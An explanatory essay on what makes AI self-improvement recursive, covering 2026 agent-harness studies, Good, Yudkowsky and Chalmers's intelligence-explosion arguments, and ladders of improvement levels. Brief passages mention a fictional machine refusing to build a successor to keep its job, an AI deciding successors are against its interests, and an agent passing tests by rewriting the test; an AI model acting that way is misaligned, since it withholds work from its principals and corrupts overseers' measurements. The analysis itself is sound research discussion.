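# Improving the improver: what separates recursive from ordinary self-improvement

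## The difference between getting better and getting better at improving

Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes a system better at improving itself. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Most software that people call self-improving only gets better at its tasks, using a method that never changes.

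Two versions of one small experiment show the difference. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced a loop in which a large language model tunes the script that trains a much smaller one. The large model proposes a change to the script, such as a different learning rate, and the script runs for a fixed time. If the small model then predicts unseen text better than before, the loop keeps the change. Otherwise, the loop discards it and the large model tries something else. The script improves, but the search method Karpathy designed stays the same because nothing in the loop can change it.

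*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) adds a second loop around this one. After every ten trials, the same large model reads the search program's source code and the record of past trials, looks for what is limiting the search, and writes new Python code that changes how the search runs. In one run it added tabu search, which stops the search from revisiting recently tried options.

Both versions got 30 five-minute trials. From a starting point of about 1.1 bits per byte, the plain loop cut the small model's error by 0.009 on average, and the version with the rewritten search cut it by 0.045. A halfway version, which could freeze some settings and steer the search toward neglected ones but could not change the search code, did no better than the plain loop. The evidence is thin because Qu and Lu ran each version only three times, one of the three runs with the full system gained only 0.011,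 and the outer loop used extra computation that the plain loop did not get. The size of the fivefold gap therefore deserves little weight. There is still a clear difference in kind, since the plain loop improves only a training recipe while the extended loop also improves the program that writes the recipe.

That suggests calling self-improvement recursive when a change the system has made to itself, and kept, makes it better at producing further improvements.

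To count as recursive, a change must be kept and must make the system better at improving itself. A chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes an error has improved the draft, but its next conversation starts from the same place as the last one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement, and distinguishes it both from changes that persist and from changes to the procedures that generate and admit later updates. For Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, the defining question is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. This test is slightly weaker than requiring the system to get better at improving itself, since a change could also make it worse at doing so.

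### Learner, learning procedure, improver, evaluator

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts of such a system using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp.

The *learner* is the part that does the tasks and is measured on them. For the arm, it is the controller that turns camera images into movements. The *learning procedure* is the set of rules that turn experience, or the results of a search, into changes to the learner. For the arm, these rules determine which missed grasps to collect, how to judge them, and how to train on them. An engineer who adds one corrected grasp to the training data changes the learner, while an engineer who changes the rule for picking which missed grasps need correcting changes the learning procedure and is therefore an *improver*.

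An improver is whatever proposes or selects changes to the learning procedure or the system's own design. It can be a person, a fixed rule, a search program or a trained model. The *evaluator* scores each proposed change, and the score determines whether the change is kept. In Karpathy's loop, the evaluator is the small model's error after training. For the robot, it might be a detector that registers whether the grip held.

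A *scaffold*, often called a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps. In a coding assistant, the scaffold includes the standing instructions, the tool that runs commands, the code that trims old messages to keep the conversation within the model's input limit, and the check that runs the tests before the assistant marks a task as done.

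All of these except the scaffold are roles, and one component can fill several of them. Qu and Lu used a single language model both to propose changes to the training script and to rewrite the search. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the same agent solves the tasks and proposes changes, in separate sessions. Some models grade their own answers during training, so they are both learner and evaluator.

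Which component counts as the improver can also depend on what one treats as the learner. If the learner in Karpathy's loop is the small text model, then the training script is the learning procedure, the search program is the improver, and Qu and Lu have improved an improver. If the learner is the script and the model together, the same search program is only a learning procedure, and Qu and Lu have revised that procedure. Luo and colleagues classify a component by what it edits. One that edits skills or data belongs to the learning procedure, while one that edits rewards, evaluators or training code is an improver. The search program edits training code, so by this rule it is an improver. The rule doesn't settle every hard case, but it stops people from turning a component into an "improver" just by renaming it.

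### How an agent can edit itself while its weights stay fixed

Most recent examples involve a language model that changes its own scaffold but not its weights. The mechanics are ordinary, though it can sound as if the model both changes and stays the same.

The weights are the numbers that training sets, but the model's behavior also depends on its instructions, the tools it can call, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and when the surrounding program lets it stop. All of these are ordinary text and code in files, so a model that can fix bugs in other people's programs can edit them too. The next time the program starts, the same model runs inside a different scaffold and behaves differently. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts the editable code into four parts: one manages the history that the model sees, one steers the model (by breaking off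 repetitive loops, for instance), one translates its output into commands and file edits, and one checks the work before the agent stops.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a plain version of the loop, which works as follows:

- The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a fixed evaluator marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
- The evaluation system groups the failures by cause, so that one-off slips do not drown out recurring problems.
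- The same model, running inside its current scaffold, receives these failure patterns and proposes several small edits to the scaffold.
- Each edited scaffold runs on the original tasks and on a second set whose logs the model never sees. An edit survives if the pass rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one.
- The program merges the surviving edits, and the next round begins from the result.

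The edits resemble fixes an engineer might make after reading the logs. For MiniMax M2.5, they made the agent create its required output files earlier and abandon unproductive tool calls sooner. For GLM-5, they preserved environment settings from one shell command to the next. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, and GLM-5's rose from 42.9% to 57.1%. Results on the second set also help determine which edits are kept, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. Still, all nine pairings of model and benchmark improved on both sets.

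This could be recursive. The model proposes edits from inside the scaffold it is editing, so a good edit might make it better at proposing edits in the next round. But we can't tell from a pass rate whether that happened, because an agent that saves its files on time will pass more tests even if it is no better at working out why it fails.

A few systems do change the weights. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a small, explicit edit to one layer of its own network, along a direction it found in its own internal activity, with no further training. Of the four model sizes tested, only the 27-billion-parameter model found an edit that held up.

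### One name for very different systems

The distinction between the two kinds of improvement matters more because people mostly use the words loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, argues that the field's "self-" vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) "conflates fundamentally different ambitions". In this vocabulary, "self-improving" can describe a model that corrects its own draft, a model that trains on its own answers, an agent that rewrites its own code, or a system that carries out AI research.

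Their remedy is to ask what a system improves and who validates the improvement. They separate "bounded self-refinement", which works against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside anchor. By their account, nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, though the proportion is rough because one annotator sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules. The division is useful, but it depends heavily on the evaluator. A system could grow steadily better at improving itself while the outside test never changed, and it is not obvious which kind of improvement that would be.

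AI companies also confuse recursion with autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says no system does this yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" and measures it largely by how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, with people still choosing the research priorities. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI on model improvement. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people already use each generation of models to write code for the next.

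A system can be highly autonomous, though, without getting better at improving. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improved three training recipes with no human involvement during the search, but the loop they used never changed.

The term has drifted again among people who build agents. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that it now covers loops that improve some artifact outside a frozen model. The paper uses the term in that sense for its own system and explicitly disclaims improving the improvement process itself. *Harness-S* (2026) likewise states that its loop has a fixed optimizer and a fixed verifier, and does not redesign the algorithm that does the improving. Such disclaimers are helpful because the results alone would not show whether the improvement process itself had improved.

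In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that spent eight days rewriting the code of an AI research agent. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite produces the agent that the next round edits.

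But the human-engineered agent did the editing throughout. A fixed improver can produce everything in that record, including the transfer to new benchmarks. The team recognized this and ran what they call an ignition test. They had one of the discovered agents and the human-engineered agent each act as editor from the same starting point, with three runs of 50 steps per editor. The average final scores were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one, and the team judged the comparison inconclusive. This is a little surprising, because the discovered agents had improved on tasks that included engineering scaffolds, which is more or less the editor's own job.

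So a system can get a lot better, in ways that generalize, without anyone knowing whether it has become better at improving. This matters because Srikanth and colleagues suppose that self-improvement can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones only if each new agent runs the improvement loop better than the agent that produced it. Good's argument relies on much the same idea. A rising benchmark score is weak evidence for either view.

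### Two questions that the criterion leaves open

Researchers disagree about how many levels of improvement a definition of recursive self-improvement should require. A system can improve its outputs, its stored knowledge and skills, its learning procedure, or its way of revising that procedure. Qu and Lu's outer loop improved the search, but nothing improved the outer loop itself, and they leave that step to future work. Luo and colleagues think one step up is not enough. They want evidence that what an improver learned from earlier repairs makes its later revisions better, and then that the improved improver helps to produce its own next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also reserves the term for gains that continue over several generations, with each successor better at making improvements than the system that produced it.

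The other is whether the system must be able to change all of itself, including its own rules for making changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that recursive self-improvement fundamentally depends on this property, self-reference. A weaker definition would require only a lasting change to how the system makes improvements, even if other parts stay out of its reach. Luo and colleagues lean towards this second view. They look at whether the component that produces revisions changes with the history of past revisions, and they allow some outer recipe to stay fixed. Requiring complete self-reference would rule out every system whose builders follow Shah and Kathrotia's advice to lock grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, so that it cannot pass a test by rewriting the test.

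## What Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers required

Many current definitions of recursive self-improvement go back to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a 2002 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, or a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers. Only Yudkowsky set out to define the term. Good and Chalmers were arguing that machine intelligence could far exceed human intelligence, so we have to infer what they required of an improver from their arguments.

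Suppose a machine designs a chess program that beats every earlier one. The new program can only play chess, and the machine that designed it is no better at designing than before. A machine has made real progress, but hardly anyone would expect an intelligence explosion to follow. Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers would give different reasons why not.

### Good's argument from general ability

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument from there is short:

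- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at it than any person, and could design even better machines.
- The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument leaves open what the new machines must be better than. If they only beat what people could have built, they might still be worse than the machine that designed them. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine people are able to build, so if it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. This works only if "people" means everyone who helped build the machine. Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, and a machine could be a better designer than each member of a team without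 being better than the whole team.

Good's argument concerns a machine that is better than people at everything, including designing machines. He therefore didn't add a separate component for self-improvement, or a second level that works on the first. The argument needs very few assumptions as a result, but it doesn't cover a machine that is brilliant at most things and mediocre at design.

The argument is also about successors, since Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles nobody could guess in advance. He brought up self-modification only as a fallback. In a science fiction story he mentioned, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, but he said nothing about it rewriting its own program.

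Good proposed a rule for how the first machine might learn. Each connection would have a small chance of moving up one step in strength when the machine used it successfully, and a small chance of moving down one step after a long period without use. This is a learning procedure in the sense of the previous section. The explosion doesn't depend on the machine revising this rule, because the next machine can have a different one.

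Good's argument depends on what "better" means, as the chess case shows. A machine that can design only chess programs isn't ultraintelligent, so the argument never starts. An ultraintelligent machine could also design a chess program, which would be a better machine in one obvious sense, but no explosion would follow. For the argument to continue past the first step, "better" has to include being better at design. We then need a reason to think that the first machine could build such a successor, and Good's definition tells us only that the first machine is better at design than people are.

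### Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky made the change in the improver explicit. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" and self-improvement as separate reasons why AI might pass the human level quickly. The difference becomes clear in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002; published in a book in 2007), which defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

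The paper divides any process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", the stock of things the improver works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. Yudkowsky's main example is human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so culture has grown exponentially, but human brains have hardly changed. In a *strongly* self-improving process, such as that of a seed AI, improvements to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

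For Yudkowsky, acceleration does not make a process recursive, since culture accelerated while its improver stayed constant. He takes the improver in this example to be the brain, so he classifies the scientific method as content, even though it changed how people make discoveries. Someone who took the improver to be a research community, with its methods and instruments, could classify the scientific method as a change to the improver.

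Suppose an AI rewrites the part of itself that retrieves memories. The AI is now partly the cause of that component, along with its programmers. If the AI later becomes more intelligent, it can rewrite the component again and do it better. Yudkowsky calls the process of an AI becoming the cause of its own parts "self-encapsulation". A second round of improvement doesn't guarantee a third, and if the AI has taken over only a few small components, the effects will be minor compared with the programmers' work.

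Yudkowsky describes several stages through which self-improvement might pass:

- An AI applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more to improve. This is like an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
- An AI searches for improvements, but each further gain costs exponentially more computing power, and the kinds of improvement it can find are limited.
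- An AI can see many possible improvements at any time, but only its programmers' work makes it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
- An AI's own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to see possibilities that it couldn't see before.

The AI's own work widens its range of possible improvements only at the last of these stages. Even then, progress might depend on people. Yudkowsky treats open-ended self-improvement, which continues without human programmers, as a further possibility.

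In Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, the programmers and the AI improve the system together, and the programmers dominate the early stages. Yudkowsky also counts the ability to absorb new hardware among the advantages of artificial minds. Later usage sometimes excludes human involvement. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Self-improvement can be recursive while humans still help, though the less help the process needs, the further it has gone.

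Yudkowsky also left the speed of self-improvement open. He argued that human culture grew exponentially because an already powerful intelligence was working on it. A seed AI would start with a very weak improver, so its early progress might be slower than exponential. Later progress might be faster, because the improver would itself be improving. He warned against treating recursive self-improvement as an easy way to create AI, because a system needs considerable intelligence before the feedback helps much.

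In the chess case, the new program adds to the content base but doesn't change the improver. If ideas from this program made the next chess program easier to design, the process would be weakly self-improving, however quickly the programs got stronger. Yudkowsky pictures a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes. A spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. Chess skill like that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, doesn't generalize outside its domain.

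### Chalmers's extendible method and proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument with its assumptions in the open. In this version, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

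- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

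Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that we could in principle emulate a human brain, and that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, then so can we. The reasoning behind the other two premises is what matters for improvers.

#### From AI to AI+

For this step, Good had guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Chalmers relies instead on an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones.

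Some methods of creating intelligence can't be extended to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is more promising, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Even if the first AI came from a method that couldn't be extended, Chalmers thinks it would help us find one that could.

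People extend the method at this step. The AI it produces doesn't have to contribute anything, so a method can be extendible even if the improver is entirely human.

#### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers's argument requires each system to be able to create something significantly more intelligent than anything its predecessor could create. This rests on the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

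The mathematics is simple. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis says that if a is more intelligent than b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. The best machine it can build must then be at least 10% better than the best people can build, or at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the human level. After n generations, the level is at least 1.1ⁿ. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough.

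The proportionality thesis might be false, however. Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total increase never gets much beyond 21%. There is no explosion, even though every machine in the series can create a better machine than its predecessor could. The thesis therefore requires more than recursion, because it also sets a minimum for how much each gain must contribute to the next.

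Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts that they will prevent an explosion. He argues that even among humans, small differences in design ability can have enormous effects. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. I find this weak support, because one exceptional designer is little evidence of whether gains will hold up over 49 generations of machines.

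The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the steady 10% gains above would be equal steps, each a smaller percentage of the total than the last. Chalmers accepts that the argument will succeed on some scales and fail on others, and asks for one that matches our intuitive sense of what far greater intelligence would mean.

#### How the two assumptions work together

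An extendible method means there is some way to produce better systems, and the proportionality thesis means those systems are also better at producing systems. In the terms used earlier, the extendible method makes the learning procedure open to improvement, and the thesis turns a gain in the learner into an improver gain. Together they have the same effect as "improving the improver" in other accounts, without a separate component whose task is improvement.

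Neither an extendible method nor the proportionality thesis is enough alone. With only an extendible method, engineers could improve a training algorithm for decades while the models it produced contributed nothing to the next version. If only the proportionality thesis held, there might be no way to build the first machine more intelligent than its makers.

Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a *self-amplifying capacity*, such as programming ability, where having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, could grow with it if they are correlated with it. In principle the process could start well below the human level, and Chalmers mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a theoretical example.

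I think this version is better than the original because it places the requirement correctly and gives the clearest answer in the chess case. Playing strength isn't self-amplifying, since a program that plays better chess is no better at creating chess programs. The method that produced the program might well be extendible, and people could use it to get stronger programs for years. Chess would take part in an explosion only if something else, such as programming ability, were amplifying itself and chess programs improved as a result.

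### Where the three accounts differ

| | Good | Yudkowsky | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the improver change? | Yes, better designers take over | Yes, or the process is only weakly self-improving | Yes, each system can create more than its predecessor could |
| Must it change itself? | No, it can build successors | Yes, a seed AI modifies itself | No, either route works |
| Must the process repeat? | Yes, for an explosion | Not indefinitely, since the feedback can fade | Yes, until it reaches superintelligence |
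| Must it accelerate? | Good gives no rate | No | No, equal percentage gains are enough |

The next round has a better improver whether the current one rewrites itself or builds a better designer and hands over the work. The difference matters more for the machine's motives. Chalmers notes that an AI+ might decide that creating successors is not in its interests, which is the problem in Good's science fiction story. Such a machine might still be willing to upgrade itself.

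Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that Good only implied repetition, in which one machine creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Chalmers made the number of generations part of the argument. Yudkowsky's distinction depends instead on whether improvements reach the improver at all, so a system could meet his requirement and then run out of improvements after two rounds.

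Acceleration is easy to confuse with recursion because faster machines can also shorten each round. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, and the first takes two years to design its successor, then the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. An infinite series is physically impossible, but the example shows that the intervals shrink because the machines get faster, not because they get more intelligent. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines an intelligence explosion as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence, so speed is part of that definition even though it isn't part of the recursive mechanism.

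*Against the singularity hypothesis* goes further. The hypothesis it examines has three components: a quantity that grows, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. A good argument against acceleration would defeat that hypothesis, but it wouldn't rule out Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, which requires only that an AI can improve its own improver.

Some newer definitions drop the one requirement that Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers shared, that the improved system be a better designer. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares Anthropic's definition with the older ones. Anthropic's definition is about successors, as Good's argument is, but its wording doesn't require the successor to be a better designer. An AI that built its exact equal without human help would qualify. J. S. Hall points out that the ability to create an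 equal doesn't imply the ability to improve without limit. A line of such machines could continue forever without any of them being better than the first at making the next.

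## Four rungs, from better outputs to a better improver

A system can improve four things, which form a ladder: its outputs, the knowledge and skills that produce them, the learning procedure that produces the knowledge, and the improver that produces new learning procedures.

### A route planner on each rung

Suppose a delivery company has a program that plans a van's route through 40 stops every morning.

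On rung 1, only the output gets better. The program finds a 92-kilometer route, searches for another minute, and finds one of 88 kilometers. Its stored knowledge and methods stay the same. One can test for this by restarting the program and giving it the next day's stops. If the extra minute of searching the day before makes no difference to the new route, the improvement was on rung 1.

On rung 2, the program keeps something it can use again. Each night it checks 200 random detours against the day's traffic records and stores the ones that would have saved time. After a few weeks it has stored the lane behind the station, which is faster than the main road before nine o'clock. Its routes on new days are shorter, but it still looks for shortcuts the same way. If deleting the store brings back the original program, with its old routes and its old way of learning, the improvement was on rung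 2.

On rung 3, the program changes how it searches for shortcuts, starting with the junctions where vans have waited longest instead of picking detours at random. It now finds six useful shortcuts in 200 tries, up from three. Deleting the stored shortcuts no longer restores the original program, because it will now learn the town in a different way. However, the program still gets new search rules the same way as before. Once a month, it makes ten random variations on its current rule, tries them on old records, and keeps the best one.

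On rung 4, the program changes how it comes up with search rules. It used to vary them at random. Now it looks at the results of past variations, finds that the ones using traffic data usually did best, and builds more like them. The test for this is to delete the shortcuts, restore the original search rule, and keep only the new way of proposing rules. If the program then proposes different rules than it did before, the change affected the improver.

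These tests identify only what changed, so a new way of proposing search rules could be worse than the old one and still count as a change on rung 4. Rung 4 also leaves something fixed, in this case the routine that goes through past results. Changes to that routine could form a fifth rung, unless the program can apply the routine to itself.

The rung also depends on what counts as the learner. If only the small text model counts, Karpathy's loop is on rung 3 and Qu and Lu's extension is on rung 4. If the training script counts too, both move down a rung.

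### Better answers and better-trained models

Revising a draft answer belongs on rung 1, and the gains can be narrower than they look. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation across nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less reliably.

Extra computation of this kind usually leaves nothing behind after the answer, so Niu and colleagues separate it from learning during use, which changes a model's weights, prompts or memory. Some updates last only until a session ends, so the distinction depends on when the system is reset. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state the reset point. For example, a robot that backs up after a slipped grasp and tries again has improved within one attempt.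 It moves to rung 2 only if something from that attempt still helps after someone resets the scene and the robot's short-term context.

A model that trains on its own filtered solutions is on rung 2. In STaR (2022), a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, then trains only on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model then repeats the process. The weights change in every round, but Luo and colleagues point out that the recipe for generating, filtering and training stays the same.

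Self-rewarding models are harder to place because the model also grades its own answers, so its grading changes as it trains. Luo and colleagues allow that this could be a better learning procedure if the new grader trains the model better than the old one did, though the grading instructions and the training recipe don't change. Such a system is on rung 2 and perhaps partly on rung 3.

Stored skills are also on rung 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes small programs, tests them, and saves the useful ones in a library. The guide also ranks forms of self-improvement by depth, with changes to a model's weights ranked deeper than changes to its prompt. Depth is independent of the rung. A model that retrains all its weights on its own answers is on rung 2, while an agent that edits one line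 of the prompt it uses to invent new search methods is on rung 4.

### Why self-play in Go stays on rung 2

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go without human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero therefore plays against itself, trains the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and repeats the process with the stronger network.

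This does look recursive, because the player helps to make its own successor. A better network improves the search, which produces better training games, which produce a better network.

But if its network were reset to its random starting weights, AlphaZero would learn Go the way it did the first time, apart from chance, because all of its gains were in the trained weights. Its designers wrote the search rule, the training rule and the self-play schedule, and playing doesn't change them.

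Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, distinguish running a training procedure from revising it. A fixed procedure may keep refitting a component that it uses, such as a learned judge of success, and they count this as running the procedure. Revising it means changing something like its objective, update rule, curriculum or standard for selecting changes. So even if a Go player counts as part of the learning procedure because it supplies the training games, improving the player doesn't revise the procedure. A fresh network would probably learn faster from a champion's games than from its own clumsy ones, but it would still learn by the old rule.

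None of this limits how strong the player can become. Turchin (2018) argues in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that many small gains in hardware, learning and code could multiply into a mild superintelligence without any recursion. Conversely, a program that rewrote its own training rule would be on rung 3 even if it played Go badly.

### Systems that learn how to learn

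Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones faster. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, searches for the settings, network designs and training recipes that people would otherwise choose by hand. Either can reach rung 3, depending on what it produces.

MAML, a form of meta-learning, finds starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. Those steps follow a fixed rule, so MAML doesn't find a new way to learn. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the starting weights as something acquired that helps later learning. DiscoRL, by contrast, learned an update rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It developed the rule across many agents and environments, then applied it to benchmarks it hadn't used during development. Because this rule is a new learning procedure, DiscoRL belongs on rung 3.

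In a method called RL², one network holds both a learning procedure and what that procedure has learned. A long training phase writes a fast learning algorithm into the network's weights. The weights then stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new task through a temporary internal state. Han and colleagues want to record changes to the weights separately from changes to the internal state, because only the changes to the weights last.

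AutoML reaches rung 3 when it changes a training recipe. Eureka, a robotics system, does something similar by rewriting the code that rewards a simulated robot during training. The search for new neural network designs is a less clear case, since it changes the learner's structure but not its training rules. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* summarizes Yampolskiy's three-way classification of software, in which this search is the example of *weak* recursive self-improvement.

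People usually write the outer search in these systems, and it doesn't learn from its own results. DERL, which works on text-based and mathematical reasoning tasks, is an exception. One model proposes rewards, other models learn from them, and DERL trains the proposer on how well those learners do. A fixed rule still governs the proposer's training, as it does AlphaZero's. DERL is on rung 4 because the model it trains revises a learning procedure, whereas the model AlphaZero trains plays Go.

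Agents that edit their own editing procedure are also on rung 4. STOP gives an improvement program its own code as input, and Hyperagents combine the code for doing tasks with the code for making changes in one editable program, according to the summary in *Dalek* (2026).

### Yudkowsky's five levels

In 2008, Yudkowsky divided the work behind an achievement into five levels:

- The *object* level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.
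- *Knowledge* is an understanding of something like gravity.
- *Metaknowledge* is knowledge of how to make discoveries, with science as the main example.
- The *cognitive* level is the brain's own algorithms, which do the thinking but which we can't observe from the inside.
- The *metacognitive* level is whatever built those algorithms. For people this was natural selection, and for an AI it is initially the programmers.

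A better bridge is on rung 1, and better physics is on rung 2. Rung 3 includes both metaknowledge and the cognitive level, since scientific methods and brain algorithms both help determine how experience becomes knowledge. The metacognitive level is the improver, so a change to it is on rung 4.

Yudkowsky separated metaknowledge from cognition because, as in his 2002 account, science left the brain unchanged. By calling human brains constant, he meant that their rules for rewiring stay the same, even though ordinary learning keeps changing their connections.

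According to Yudkowsky, recursion begins when the metacognitive level becomes part of the object level. An AI that rewrites its own memory system is solving a specific problem, like building a bridge, but the solution changes how the AI thinks. Anything it learns about programming can then improve its learning algorithms. A single change can be on rungs 3 and 4 at once, because the system that uses the learning procedure also designs it.

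The AI also needs a measure of "better", since a new algorithm might retrieve memories faster but less accurately. Yudkowsky expected a sophisticated AI to judge the trade-off by what the memories were for.

### The ladders of 2026

Several groups proposed their own levels in 2026. They disagree about where recursion begins, partly because some define their levels by something other than what changes.

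*The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues, defines five levels by how much of the improvement process the system takes over. The levels progress from carrying out improvements, through choosing strategies and acquiring experience, to revising the improvement mechanism. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own system on the first three. There, a language model writes a robot skill, tests it in simulation and repairs it, while the model's weights, tools and way of diagnosing failures stay fixed. All three levels therefore fit within rung 2. A system can move up through much of Duan's scale by doing more of the work itself, without changing how it learns.

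According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Duan and colleagues divide the fifth level in two. Self-improvement at this level is *structural* if the system keeps a revision to its improvement mechanism and uses it in later rounds. It is *effective* if the revision also produces better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by an independent assessment.

Wang and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents uses levels L0 to L4 to classify how an agent evolves, and a separate reliability ladder to rate how well the changes have been verified. Tencent Hy's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents*, which introduced the survey, emphasizes that the evidence for an update must not come from the thing being tested. Wang and colleagues also treat transfer to new tasks as a separate question.

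Zhou and colleagues combine several questions in one scale for robots:

- At L0, the robot makes no lasting change on its own.
- At L1, it changes how it does a task, and gets better at that task.
- At L2, it also changes how it improves, but the gain is still on one task.
- At L3, it changes only how it does tasks, but the gain carries over to other tasks.
- At L4, it also changes how it improves, with gains across tasks.
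- At L5, each revised improvement procedure also produces a better robot than the previous procedure would have, from the same start and on the same budget.

A "task" here is a sequence of skills. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking one up from the top of a cabinet, but taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must first open the door.

*Who Improves the Robot?* counts only L5 as recursive self-improvement, and none of the systems it surveys reaches that level. The order of the levels is odd for a reader interested in recursion, because a robot at L2 changes how it improves and a robot at L3 doesn't. The scale also has no separate level for rung 4, because Zhou and colleagues treat everything that produces or judges lasting changes as one improvement procedure, which can revise itself.

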